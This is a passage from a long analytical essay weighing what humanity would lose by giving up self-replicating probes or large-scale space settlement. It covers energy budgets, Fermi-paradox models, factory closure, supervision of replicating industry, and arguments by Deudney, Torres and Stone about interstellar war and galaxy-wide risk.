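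This step also depends on self-replication, because the mines, factories and collectors copy themselves as a system, though no collector does so alone. If the replicators weigh only 30 grams, this step is the easiest one to do without. People who captured a millionth of the Sun's light could then collect enough energy for any version of the launch within about 700 years, without dismantling Mercury. With 500-ton replicators, collecting enough energy at the same rate would take more than 700 million years.

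### The energy bill

The table shows how long a complete swarm would take to supply the energy for each version of the plan, allowing for energy losses in the collectors and launchers.

| What slows the probe | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
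| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| Expansion of the universe | 99% | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row relies on the fact that a coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. Only probes to the most distant galaxies would slow down enough to land without a rocket, so this version could not reach everything by itself. (Ord's total of 20 billion reachable galaxies is higher because it assumes travel at the speed of light and counts about three times as many galaxies in the same volume.)

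Because of the same loss of speed, probes that leave at half the speed of light reach only 3 percent as many galaxies as those that leave at 99 percent of light speed. They could make up some of the difference by stopping on the way to build a new launcher, but that requires an industry at every stop.

Once a replicator arrived, it would build a swarm around its new star and launch probes to all the other stars in that galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations of launches to reach nearly every star within range. Earlier writers usually imagined settlers hopping from star to star, but a longer trip between galaxies mainly means a longer wait.

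### What giving up APM would cost the plan

Without APM, a civilization might have to send 500-ton replicators instead of 30-gram ones. Launching them would then take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output instead of six hours. That delay is about 0.001 percent of a billion-year future. If three galaxies become unreachable each year, as Ord estimates, an 11,400-year delay would lose about 34,000 of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach. Giving up APM alone therefore need not prevent settlement, provided that a factory like Freitas's can work.

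The energy figures don't show whether there is enough fuel. A fission rocket for a 500-ton replicator would weigh almost 600 million tons, and the whole fleet would need tens of thousands of times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg expect to find in Mercury. Fusion would suit heavy replicators better. Based on Freitas's figures for its atmosphere, Jupiter holds over a hundred times as much fuel as a fusion-powered fleet would use. Armstrong and Sandberg also think that aiming at one galaxy in each cluster and spreading out from there could cut the energy by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

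Engineers are also working on replicators that don't require APM or rely on a design from 1980. Alex Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) proposes 3D-printing whole robots, including motors and electronics, from materials that should be available in every star system. Ellery's group has already printed electric motors, but this is an early step because a probe would also have to print the printer.

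The choice of rocket would matter far more than the weight of the replicator. A civilization limited to fission rockets would lose 97 percent of the galaxies that antimatter rockets could reach, while one limited to heavy replicators would lose almost none. Without self-replication, a small cargo could not grow into an industry. A civilization could instead send fleets of probes that don't replicate, but *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) found replicating probes superior for searches of more than 1,000 stars.

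### Why does no galaxy look settled?

If the plan is as easy as it seems, it is strange that nobody else has carried it out. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if our galaxy had other civilizations, some would have reached Earth by now. The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding self-replicating probes. A civilization would have to build only a few, and their descendants would visit the remaining stars "with no further expense to the original species" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*, 2026). Tipler thought the probes would fill the galaxy within 300 million years, and concluded that no other intelligent species exists.

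Freitas's own probe design made the argument more plausible, but he dismissed it as a "sophism" in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985). One weakness of the argument is that people have searched very little of the solar system, so a small, quiet probe could already be here. A civilization that had rebuilt whole galaxies would be harder to miss.

Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now, and the result makes the Fermi paradox harder to explain. The number is 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99 percent of the speed of light.

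Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reduced the problem to three numbers: how often a galaxy starts a wave of probes, how fast the waves travel, and how early the first could have begun. In the model, a wave spreads in all directions, and no new observers arise in the galaxies it has passed. The share of galaxies filled by today is then:

share filled = 1 − e^(−N)

N is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now. Half the universe is full when N is 0.69, and 99.9 percent is full when N is 6.9. A tenfold increase in how often waves start is therefore enough to take the universe from half full to almost completely full.

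Kipping sets the earliest start at 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because a technological species took about that long to appear on Earth. A more cautious version adds 2.8 billion years for the first known rocky planets to form. With the cautious start and waves moving at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full today if one galaxy in 240,000 had ever launched a wave. With the earlier start, one in a million would be enough. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

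The model shows that if such probes work as Tipler imagined, almost nobody has ever launched them, but it doesn't show that anyone can build them. How much would be lost by giving the probes up depends heavily on why launches are so rare.

If intelligent life is extremely rare, the galaxies are empty and the loss is as large as Bostrom's totals suggest, but a civilization loses nothing by renouncing the probes if they can't work. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) raises this last possibility, doubting that a real machine could survive the trip and keep copying itself without a fatal buildup of errors. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has so few generations of launches that errors may be less of a problem than in Tipler's. Even counting the doublings after each landing, a design would go through a few hundred rounds of copying, while Freitas estimated that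 significant evolution would take about a million generations.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a technical limit would have to block every method that any species ever invents. That is a good reason to doubt that a limit explains the silence, but the silence should still lower our confidence that the probes would work. If our confidence fell from 90 percent to 45 percent, the expected loss from giving up the probes would halve.

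Perhaps every civilization that could build the probes decides not to. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler that a single probe multiplying without restraint could turn the entire galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years. They argued that any species clever enough to build one would see the danger. In that case relinquishment would be common, the galaxies would be as empty as if we were alone, and each civilization that refused would lose as much as we would.

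This explanation has to hold for every civilization, and for every faction within it that has the resources to launch probes. Armstrong and Sandberg list several groups that might want to go: people spreading life or their religion, minorities escaping a dominant power, and governments seeking to occupy the galaxies first so that nobody can escape to them. By Kipping's figures, the explanation would fail with even one exception per million galaxies.

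Civilizations might instead destroy themselves before they can launch anything. The silence would then be evidence that advanced technology is risky, but it would not reduce what a surviving civilization could achieve with it. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the period between inventing the dangerous technologies and launching the probes could be as short as a few decades, so some civilizations should survive it.

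The loss would be much smaller if another civilization already controlled the galaxies. An early civilization could have placed hidden probes everywhere with orders to stop any rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg note that this would require only one civilization to make this choice, not all of them. If such probes exist, humans might have nowhere to send their own, even if they keep the right to build them.

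Waves may also have filled much of the universe without having reached us yet. New observers can arise only where no wave has arrived, so we should expect to see an empty sky either way. How much this explains depends on how we reason from our own existence. Kipping finds that if we think of ourselves as a random pick from the observers who actually exist, our existence is little evidence of how full the universe is. The self-indication assumption instead favors theories on which more observers exist. If civilizations and waves arise at proportional rates, the number of observers is greatest when N is 1, with 63 percent of the universe already full.

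Kipping describes this weighting as heuristic, and philosophers have not agreed on either rule. But if the weighting is roughly right, other waves would be filling the remaining third while ours was still on its way. Humanity could then claim only the galaxies it reached first, so it would lose far fewer than four billion galaxies by not sending probes.

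## Settling space without self-replicating machines

Suppose that the other galaxies are empty and people promise never to send self-replicating probes to them. People could still explore space with ordinary probes or travel to other stars themselves. How much they would lose by keeping the promise depends on how far the ordinary probes and the travelers could go, and on what people could build when they arrived.

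### Probes that only look

In *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, Bjørk (2007) simulated a search of the Milky Way by probes that don't copy themselves. A large carrier flies to a distant star at a tenth of the speed of light and releases eight smaller probes. Each probe keeps flying to the nearest star that no probe has visited. After a few hundred thousand years, the eight have together flown past 40,000 stars. They return to the carrier for maintenance, and it moves on.

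Eight carriers would take 292 million years to search 400 million stars, about 4 percent of those that Bjørk thinks could have life. With 200 carriers, it would take 15.2 million years. Tipler estimated that self-replicating probes could search the whole galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, depending on their speed.

Self-replicating probes have the advantage that their numbers grow, but a civilization could also build more ordinary probes. In Bjørk's simulation, 25 times as many carriers finished 19 times as fast. If the time kept falling in proportion, 20,000 carriers could survey every star on Bjørk's list in about 4 million years. That fleet is far smaller than the hundreds of millions of probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

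Wear is a bigger problem than the number of probes. Bjørk assumes that no probe ever fails, but doubts that a real one would last long enough to visit its first 40,000 stars. A replicating probe has to survive only one trip before new machines take over, whereas a probe that never copies itself must keep replacing its worn parts for millions of years. It therefore needs to be able to make nearly all of its parts, which is most of what a replicator does. Ellery, who wants to 3D-print replicating probes, makes the converse argument that a machine able to copy itself can also repair itself. A ban on replicators might therefore have to permit machines that could copy themselves but never do.

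Even a perfect search would preserve very little of what Bostrom counts. A probe that flies past a star can send back knowledge, but it leaves nobody living there, because settling a star requires something to stop and build. Bjørk chose fly-bys because stopping to study each star would at least halve the pace.

### Ships with people aboard

Sending people instead could still mean sending a self-replicating system. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying several couples, life support, a large database and a factory would already be a von Neumann probe, because the couples could have children and the factory could build another ship.

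So it matters what people have promised to give up. They might forbid only machines that copy themselves with nobody in charge, which would allow the crewed ship. A ban on any industry that grows by making its own equipment would rule out the ship and, taken literally, most of the present economy, since factories already make machine tools for other factories.

Armstrong and Sandberg think a crewed ship is possible but impractical. It would weigh thousands of tons, its passengers would have to get along, and it could not accelerate hard. A coilgun could not launch it, because reaching a tenth of the speed of light at a comfortable one g would require a track about 300 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The ship would probably have to carry fuel for speeding up as well as slowing down. With Armstrong and Sandberg's very efficient fusion rocket, a ship that delivered 5,000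 tons would weigh about 54,000 tons at departure. Freitas's less efficient design needed over 20,000 tons at launch for each ton it landed. At that ratio, the crewed ship would weigh more than 100 million tons.

If people can build such ships, they don't need many to start. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) models how settlement would spread through the Milky Way. Each settled system sends a ship to whichever unsettled system it can reach soonest, and the new settlement later does the same. The model applies equally to people and robotic probes, because in both cases the settlements multiply. Filling 100 billion systems takes about 36 doublings.

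Not every system is worth reaching. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use the term "Aurora effect", after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, for planets that look habitable but that people can't live on. In the Sun's part of the galaxy, a ship with a range of 10 light years could reach about ten stars. By the model's formulas, settlers could cross the galaxy from system to system if about 40 percent of systems were suitable. If fewer were, they would sometimes have to wait for a suitable star to drift into range.

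Stars move fast enough to keep this wait tolerably short. The fastest travel at about 100 kilometers per second relative to their neighbors and would carry their settlements with them. Crossing the galaxy at that speed takes 300 million years, so a crossing could take no longer than that, however slow the ships are. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues conclude that ships moving at only 30 kilometers per second, like the interplanetary probes we can build now, would settle the galaxy in roughly a billion years or less.

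The same group simulated even slower ships in 2021. According to Centauri Dreams, the ships traveled at about 10 kilometers per second, each settlement launched at most one every 100,000 years, and settlements lasted 100 million years. Gizmodo reports that settlements still filled the entire inner part of the galaxy within a billion years, though outward expansion stalled where stars are sparse.

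These speeds are more practical for dormant machines than for families, because at 10 kilometers per second a journey of 10 light years takes 300,000 years, about as long as our species has existed. The same journey takes a thousand years at 1 percent of the speed of light and a century at 10 percent. If ships traveled at 1 percent of light speed, each new settlement needed a century before it could launch one, and every system were suitable, the group's formulas give a crossing time of just under 30 million years. Even if settlers took that long to reach every star, the delay would lose only 0.6 percent of a 5-billion-year future.

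Settlements that die out could cause a larger and more lasting loss. In the long run, the model gives:

share of suitable systems that are settled = 1 − (time between launches ÷ lifetime of a settlement)

If an average settlement lasts ten times as long as it takes to found another, a tenth of the suitable systems are empty at any time. If settlements die before they can found another, the whole population eventually disappears, though some close groups of stars can by chance keep resettling one another for longer. The 2021 simulation's lifetime of 100 million years is therefore a generous assumption, and several readers of Centauri Dreams objected to it. But the same formula applies to replicating machines, so people lose by giving them up only if the machines would last longer or launch more often than settlers.

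### Why the industry has to grow

Crewed starships need a growing industry before they leave. Centauri Dreams' *Lost in Time and Lost in Space* puts the power needed for many interstellar designs at around 100 trillion watts, roughly five times what humanity uses now, and compares this with a 100-megawatt ship for trips to Mars, which is nearly within our means. The interstellar ship would need a million times as much power as the Mars ship. If we needed an economy a million times as large as today's to afford it, growth of 2 percent a year would get us there in about 700 years.

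Growth matters even more for using a star's full output. Suppose people began taking Mercury apart with Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometer of solar panels, and maintained those panels but never added more.

At Mercury's distance, the Sun delivers about 9 billion watts to that area. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, 300 million watts of this would go into lifting material, so:

300 million watts ÷ 9 million joules per kilogram ≈ 33 kilograms per second, or 10⁹ kilograms a year

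Mercury weighs 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. The panels would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ years to remove it all, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. By the time the Sun dies, in about 5 billion years, they would have lifted 1/60,000 of the planet.

A factory on Earth could send more panels, but this would not help enough if the factory never grew. The table assumes that the factory sends one square kilometer of panels every day.

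| How people supply the panels | Time to remove Mercury |
|---|---|
| One square kilometer, with no additions | 3 × 10¹⁴ years |
| One more every day, each lasting 25 years | 34 billion years |
| One more every day, each lasting forever | 1.3 million years |
| Collectors power the making of more collectors | 31 years |

The last figure is Armstrong and Sandberg's. If panels wear out after 25 years, daily deliveries eventually only replace the losses, and the total area levels off at about 9,000 square kilometers. An industry of fixed size can maintain only a fixed amount of equipment, so a civilization that gave up all industrial growth could never collect more than a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy.

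People could supervise this growth, however. If inspectors stopped all work for ten years after each of the 55 doublings needed for a full swarm, they would delay the swarm by 550 years. A stricter rule might require a human supervisor for every square kilometer of collectors, so that the industry could grow only as fast as the population. At 1 percent growth a year, 55 doublings would take about 3,800 years, or one part in 260,000 of a billion-year future. The full swarm would have about 4 × 10¹⁶ supervisors, a five-hundredth of the number of people Newberry thinks the Sun could support.

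Engineers designing self-replicating factories have often planned for some human supervision. The Space Studies Institute, an American research group, held workshops on lunar factories from 1978 to 1980. Participants considered crewed and uncrewed versions that would weigh 15 to 107 tons and double every 90 days, according to Freitas and Merkle. The best-known design for a self-replicating factory, in NASA's *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), was to be remotely controlled and reprogrammable. Radio signals take under three seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so operators on Earth could approve every copy.

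A ban on machines copying themselves without supervision would therefore sacrifice very little in the Solar System. Near another star, the supervisors would have to live there, because getting an answer from Earth would take years.

### Can a factory make all its own parts?

An industry far from Earth has to make everything it needs, whether or not it has a crew. If no transportable factory can do this, unsupervised replicators would never have worked, but crewed ships would face much the same difficulty.

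NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the result of a ten-week summer study in 1980, examined the problem in the most detail. One of its designs starts with a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, which digs up soil, extracts the elements, makes parts and assembles them into a larger factory. The study group proposed to develop the technology in four stages, in which a robot would first build a copy of itself from finished parts, then build other things from them too, then make the parts from sheets and bars of metal, and finally start from rock and soil. Ellery describes a modest experiment from 2002 that demonstrated some of the self-assembly a replicating lunar rover would need, which is still very far from replication starting with rock and soil.

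People often associate the study with 90 to 96 percent closure, meaning that the factory would make that share of its own parts. Freitas and Merkle trace the range to earlier studies, which estimated how much of a factory's mass could come from lunar material. A later volunteer project aimed for 99 percent by weight, and its lead engineer expected a "battle" over the last 1 percent.

That battle is important because imports limit how large the industry can become:

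largest possible industry = mass of imported parts ÷ (1 − closure)

With 100 tons of imported parts, settlers could equip 1,000 tons of industry if they made 90 percent of its mass locally (90 percent closure), 2,500 tons at 96 percent, and 10,000 tons at 99 percent. Freitas's interstellar factory would have to grow from about 500 tons to 346,000 tons before it built the next ship. Even if all 500 tons were spare parts, that growth would require closure of nearly 99.9 percent.

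In the Solar System, a factory that can't make all its own parts can still grow, because Earth can keep sending the rest. According to *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), robots and 3D printing could establish an industry on the Moon and in the asteroid belt within several decades, mostly with technology only modestly better than today's. At another star, an industry stops growing when its imported parts run out, unless somebody has learned to make them.

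Ellery, whose laboratory in Canada works on self-replicating machines, thinks full closure is within reach. Ellery's approach is to use as few materials as possible. Motors and electronics are essential because motors can move any machine and electronics can control it. The group's 3D-printed motor works, though people still had to wind the coils and help assemble it. Instead of computer chips, Ellery would print vacuum tubes, which need little more than tungsten, nickel, glass and a few alloys. The tubes are bulky, so they would form simple circuits that imitate networks of neurons. The group had not printed any tubes when Ellery wrote this. Ellery calls the conditions for closure "strict and unforgiving".

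Peter Marinko, a metallurgist who has worked in industrial engineering, is much more doubtful. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), he complains that discussions of such probes usually cover the hardest part in a single sentence, "mines local material and builds a copy".

Marinko's first objection is that concentrating an asteroid's useful elements is much harder than digging them up. On Earth, miners do this with gravity, water and air, and an asteroid has almost none of these. Magnets and electric fields might work instead, but nobody has used them in weightlessness on an industrial scale, and they handle fine, sticky dust badly. Ellery would choose asteroids that are about half metal. Warm carbon monoxide can then turn the nickel, iron and cobalt into separate compounds, which yield the pure metals. Readers of Marinko's essay added that a factory could spin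 to create artificial gravity. The Moon and Mercury have gravity of their own, so this objection mainly concerns asteroids.

Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which people make in other furnaces. Marinko knows of no study that works out how to start this cycle from raw rock. Ellery's plan avoids some of the problem. The carbon monoxide process needs only 55 to 175 degrees Celsius, and another process extracts metal from solid oxides at 900 to 1,000 degrees, well below the melting point of iron. But one of Ellery's ways of making silicon requires 1,600 degrees, so that step would still need heat-resistant linings. A ship could bring the first linings, which would give settlers time to learn to make more.

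Marinko's third objection is that the parts a factory with 96 percent closure can't make for itself are the hardest to make, including chips, precise bearings, sensors and wire insulation. On Earth, nearly all wire insulation is plastic made from oil. The objection seems too strong for insulation, since Ellery proposes glass, ceramics and silicone, and several readers pointed out that asteroids contain plenty of carbon compounds. Chips are a much more serious obstacle. A chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialized inputs, and Marinko suspects that shrinking it to fit in a seed "may be the entire problem".

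A crew might make this problem easier. A replicator without people needs a computer that can run an entire industry, and Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, agrees that it would need capable AI. People can repair machines, notice mistakes and improvise, and their brains don't need to be manufactured, so settlers could manage with simpler electronics until their industry was large enough to make chips. But their ship would be heavier because it would have to carry food, air and living space.

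Marinko's last objection is that machines age. Voyager, the oldest working spacecraft, has lasted about 50 years, so we have almost no evidence about machines that must work after tens of thousands of years. Radiation makes metals brittle, thin layers of material slowly mix, and tiny whiskers of tin grow and cause short circuits. The repair equipment ages too. A faster ship reduces the damage, and one reader suggested packing probes in ice to protect them from radiation. A crew could replace parts on the way if it had enough spares or could make them.

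Marinko accepts that the laws of physics allow self-replication, but asks for a detailed plan that follows even one metal from rock to finished part. Ellery has published many of the chemical steps, but nobody has run them together as a closed system. Living things already replicate, and the world economy makes all its own parts, so an industry can do the same if it is large enough. The minimum size of such an industry is uncertain. Probes can carry 500 tons across the galaxy, but if the minimum is 500 million tons, neither probes nor settlers can easily take it to another star, and giving up the probes sacrifices much less than Armstrong and Sandberg's plan suggests.

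One of the readers proposed a compromise in case a few parts can never be made from local material. A "mother-factory" would carry a supply of these parts from star to star and build ordinary probes from local material until the supply ran out. At a century per stop, a million such ships could visit all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way in 10 million years, if their supplies lasted. But each ship could leave behind only what a factory of fixed size can build in a short stay, and settlers would still need an industry that grows.

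### Reaching other galaxies with supervisors

Crewed ships are least convincing as a substitute for probes on trips between galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so the journey would take 5 million years at half the speed of light. A community of living people is unlikely to survive that long inside a ship.

Emulated minds could travel as stored data. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in one human brain would take up 100 terabytes. At the density of DNA, a gram of storage could hold the records of about a million people. On arrival, a small computer could run a few of these minds, which could supervise the first factory from the first copy it makes. The ship would be only slightly heavier than an unsupervised probe of the same design.

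Without emulation, people would have to travel as frozen embryos or as genetic information, and machines would have to raise the first children. Ellery imagines that a probe might 3D-print adults. The necessary elements are common, though Ellery admits that arranging them "is another matter entirely". Nobody knows whether embryos could survive for millions of years.

Suppose the shelter, food supply and robots needed to raise the first children brought the cargo to 5,000 tons, ten times the weight of Freitas's factory. The energy needed to launch fusion-powered ships to every galaxy within reach would then rise from about 11,400 years of the Sun's output to about 114,000 years, which is still about 0.01 percent of a billion-year future.

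If people could not make the journey in any form, unsupervised replicators could fill other galaxies with habitats, but nobody would live in them. For anyone who measures the loss in human lives, the replicators are worth most if they can do something that arriving settlers could not, such as building an industry that is too large to carry but must exist before the first person can be raised.

In that case, people could limit the copying without forbidding it. Ellery suggests building a maximum number of generations into each machine, like the limit on how often a human cell can divide, and protecting the limit with error-correcting codes. Ellery calculates that probes that each build two copies need 24 generations to reach every star in the Milky Way. The intergalactic plan would need a few hundred. A ban on unlimited copying could therefore allow the whole plan, provided the limit worked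 every time.

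## The proposal to give up large-scale space settlement

People might be able to settle other star systems without self-replicating machines, but some writers think they shouldn't try. In their view, a civilization spread across space would probably end in war, extinction or vast suffering, so humanity would lose nothing by giving up large-scale settlement and might gain a great deal.

Giving up space settlement still has an enormous opportunity cost if settlement could go well. These writers mostly dispute how likely that is. If a peaceful settled galaxy were impossible, there would be no opportunity cost.

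### Deudney on rival worlds

The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2020), in *Dark Skies*, makes the broadest case. He starts from the record so far, in which the military powers have used space as a corridor for long-range missiles and so made nuclear war more likely. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, goes through the six ways in which Deudney thinks that settling even the Solar System could bring catastrophe. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

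1. Settlements on other worlds would become independent of Earth, with no common government to keep the peace.
2. Their people would grow apart in culture and belief, and eventually in biology.
3. Rival worlds would have terrible weapons, since anyone who can steer an asteroid away from a planet can also steer one toward it.
4. Governments that faced such threats would concentrate power, and some would become totalitarian.
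5. Settlers could also build technologies that Earth had restrained, such as superintelligence.
6. Settlement would therefore create more danger than it removed, so people should give it up.

The first step is doubtful within the Solar System. Gottlieb cites Kohler's estimate that a government can hold together if messages arrive within about three months and armies within about six. Kohler based this on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Radio signals reach Neptune in four hours, and Mariner 7 flew to Mars in 128 days in 1969. A common government looks possible for at least the inner planets, though Britain lost its American colonies when letters took only a month or two.

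Deudney's argument about asteroids is stronger. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Cirkovic 2018) gives the traditional estimate that an asteroid has a 1 in 100 million chance of wiping us out in any year. A hostile settlement would double that danger if it had even a one-in-a-million chance per century of aiming an asteroid at Earth. Gottlieb replies that launch sites around the Solar System would also help people deflect natural asteroids. But the natural danger is so small that this benefit is small too.

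The fifth step adds little. Gottlieb expects superintelligence to arrive before large settlements or alongside them, which seems right given how much faster AI is advancing than space travel. In a 2023 review, *Dark Skies*, the blogger Bayesian Investor complains that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that things would go better under his own policies. That comparison matters because people who stay on Earth can also fight wars and build dangerous machines.

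Deudney would forgo settlements on Mars and the asteroids, as well as large structures in space. On the earlier estimates, a civilization confined to Earth could support 10²¹ lives, if most were emulated minds, while one that gave up only interstellar travel could support 10³³. The wider ban would therefore give up about a trillion times as many lives as it allows, all within the Solar System, where a common government has the best chance of working.

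### Torres on war between the stars

The philosopher Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, applied similar reasoning to the whole galaxy. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, an article for Nautilus, draws on Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government to protect them fall into a war of all against all:

1. Settlers on different planets would evolve, alter their own bodies and minds, and develop different beliefs, until they were separate species that could hardly understand one another.
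2. Without understanding there would be little trust, so each species would arm itself and alarm its neighbors.
3. No government could keep the peace, because a call for help from 20 light years away takes 20 years to arrive.
4. Threats of retaliation would fail, because a victim with so many neighbors might not know who had attacked.
5. Defenses have often lagged behind weapons, and one short gap would be enough for annihilation.
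6. Even a peaceful species would therefore have a reason to strike first, and war would be extremely hard to avoid.

In a longer journal paper, Torres concluded that people should put off settlement, and "the longer the delay, the better". Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains that Torres would replace Bostrom's maxipok with a "maximin" rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A war across the galaxy could cause more suffering than extinction on one planet, so this rule favors staying home. But under maximin the probability of the worst outcome doesn't matter, so anyone who followed it strictly would have to avoid many ordinary activities. To persuade people who weigh probabilities, Torres has to show that war is likely, not merely possible.

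Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that distance could make war less likely, because settlers who share no resources with their neighbors and rarely hear from them have little to fight about. Cirkovic adds that an attacker would have to carry everything across light years to fight people who can draw on a whole planetary system, when billions of undefended stars are available. He also points out that people could turn into very different kinds of beings without leaving Earth, where they could attack one another much more easily.

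These replies work well against wars of conquest, but less well against an attacker who acts out of fear or wants to kill everyone, since that attacker only needs to deliver the weapon. The speed of light also limits how much warning defenders would get. A probe launched from 10 light years away at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive about five weeks after the light from its launch. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers ships so fast that their signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before they did. But such a ship could move less than 50,000 kilometers sideways in a year, so defenders who knew its course could scatter debris in its path.

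Torres also imagines weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Cirkovic calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take all the energy in more than 3,000 Suns, and considers the idea unreasonable. But killing the galaxy's inhabitants would take far less energy, especially if the weapon could copy itself.

### One careless settlement among many

A galaxy could be in danger even if nobody went to war. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues from the number of settlements:

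1. Some disasters could start in one place and destroy civilization throughout the galaxy. Stone's candidates include self-replicating machines, a hostile superintelligence and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything inside a bubble growing at the speed of light.
2. Each independent star system would have a small chance of starting such a disaster, by accident or on purpose.
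3. These chances add up across systems and over time.
4. A settled galaxy would therefore almost certainly destroy itself in the end, unless some form of government could stop every system from starting a disaster.
5. Nobody should travel to other stars until such a government exists.

The usual reply is that scattered settlements protect humanity, because a local disaster can't reach all of them. Ord, commenting on Stone's essay, put both effects into one simple model. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle a dead planet as long as at least one planet is left. For N planets:

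risk per century ≈ 0.1^N + 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

The first term is the chance that every planet fails separately in the same century, and the rest is the chance that at least one of them destroys all the others.

| Settled planets | Chance per century of losing everything | Average time until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 years |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 14 million years |
| 10 | 0.001% | 10 million years |
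| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 years |
| 1 million | 63% | About a century |

Six planets are the safest number. But a larger civilization also contains more life while it lasts, so we should multiply the number of planets by the time they survive. One planet would be inhabited for about 10 centuries. Ten planets would total a million planet-centuries, and so would a thousand planets or a million. Beyond the first ten or so, extra settlements only fit the same amount of life into less time. On these assumptions, people would lose almost nothing by giving up large-scale settlement, but nearly everything by giving up the first few planets.

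Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, and a lower risk per planet would make a larger civilization worthwhile. But for 100 billion settlements to have a fair chance of lasting 5 billion years, each settlement's risk of starting a galaxy-wide disaster would have to be only about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁸ per century.

The total risk keeps growing because the model assumes that every settlement carries a separate risk that never changes. Two other commenters on Stone's essay suggest sending AI monitors with all the settlers to stop them from doing anything that could destroy the galaxy. If the design had a 99 percent chance of working perfectly everywhere, the total risk would be at most 1 percent, however many settlements there were. Ord makes the related point that the true chance of disaster has to be tiny, but people don't need to be equally certain that it is.

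The risk could also fall over time. If the combined risk from all settlements started at 1 percent per century and halved every century, the total risk over the whole future would be less than 2 percent. Or most settlements might be unable to start a disaster. Ord imagines people living with simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside.

The growth would also stop if people could contain the disasters. Lukas Finnveden, one of the commenters who suggested monitors, expects an advanced civilization to find and destroy hostile replicators before they become too dangerous. He also questions Stone's 50 percent estimate for vacuum decay, which came from a survey about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle. The respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger it. If people did trigger it, the expansion of the universe would offer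 some protection, because the most distant settled galaxies would be too far apart for even light to pass between them.

Stone later explained that "probably" in the essay's title meant "just over 50% chance". That risk is frightening, but it leaves an almost even chance of a future far larger than anything possible around one star.

### More minds, more suffering

A civilization that settled the galaxy could survive and still be terrible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* warns that space settlement could create vastly more minds than have ever existed, which would multiply total suffering if things went wrong. Peppiatt (2026), in *The Case Against The Stars*, says settlers might take factory farming with them, spread wild animals to new planets, live under permanent tyranny, or mistreat digital minds. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization*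 adds that more computing power makes more suffering possible, and that nobody can reduce the risk to zero.

Staying on Earth limits happiness as much as suffering. If settlers reproduced Earth's present mix of the two, settlement would multiply whatever balance we have now. The case against settlement therefore depends on whether the mix would get worse and on how much weight suffering deserves.

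Gottlieb is hopeful about the mix, because much suffering is a by-product of getting what people want cheaply, and technology may provide the same things without the suffering. For instance, raising livestock would be impractical for settlers, which would give them a strong reason to grow meat from cells. The record on Earth is less encouraging. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), breeders have made chickens grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s, and factory farms now slaughter over 70 billion a year.

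Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment from the researcher David Althaus to find out how much weight people give to suffering. People imagine a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, then say how many happy people there would have to be before they would choose to create it. Someone who answers 100,000 wants a thousand happy people for each one who suffers. That person would welcome a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones, which has ten billion happy beings for each miserable one. Someone who thinks no number is enough would consider the same future worse than extinction, and would count giving up settlement as a gain.

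Cirkovic objects that giving up settlement may not prevent the suffering. Wild animals would go on suffering on Earth and perhaps on many other planets, and aliens who settled the unused galaxies might be crueler than we are. Torres assumes that no aliens could settle them. Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects settlement to increase suffering but advises against opposing it, because many people care deeply about reaching the stars. Tomasik would rather work on making the future good if settlement happens.

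### Waiting instead of refusing

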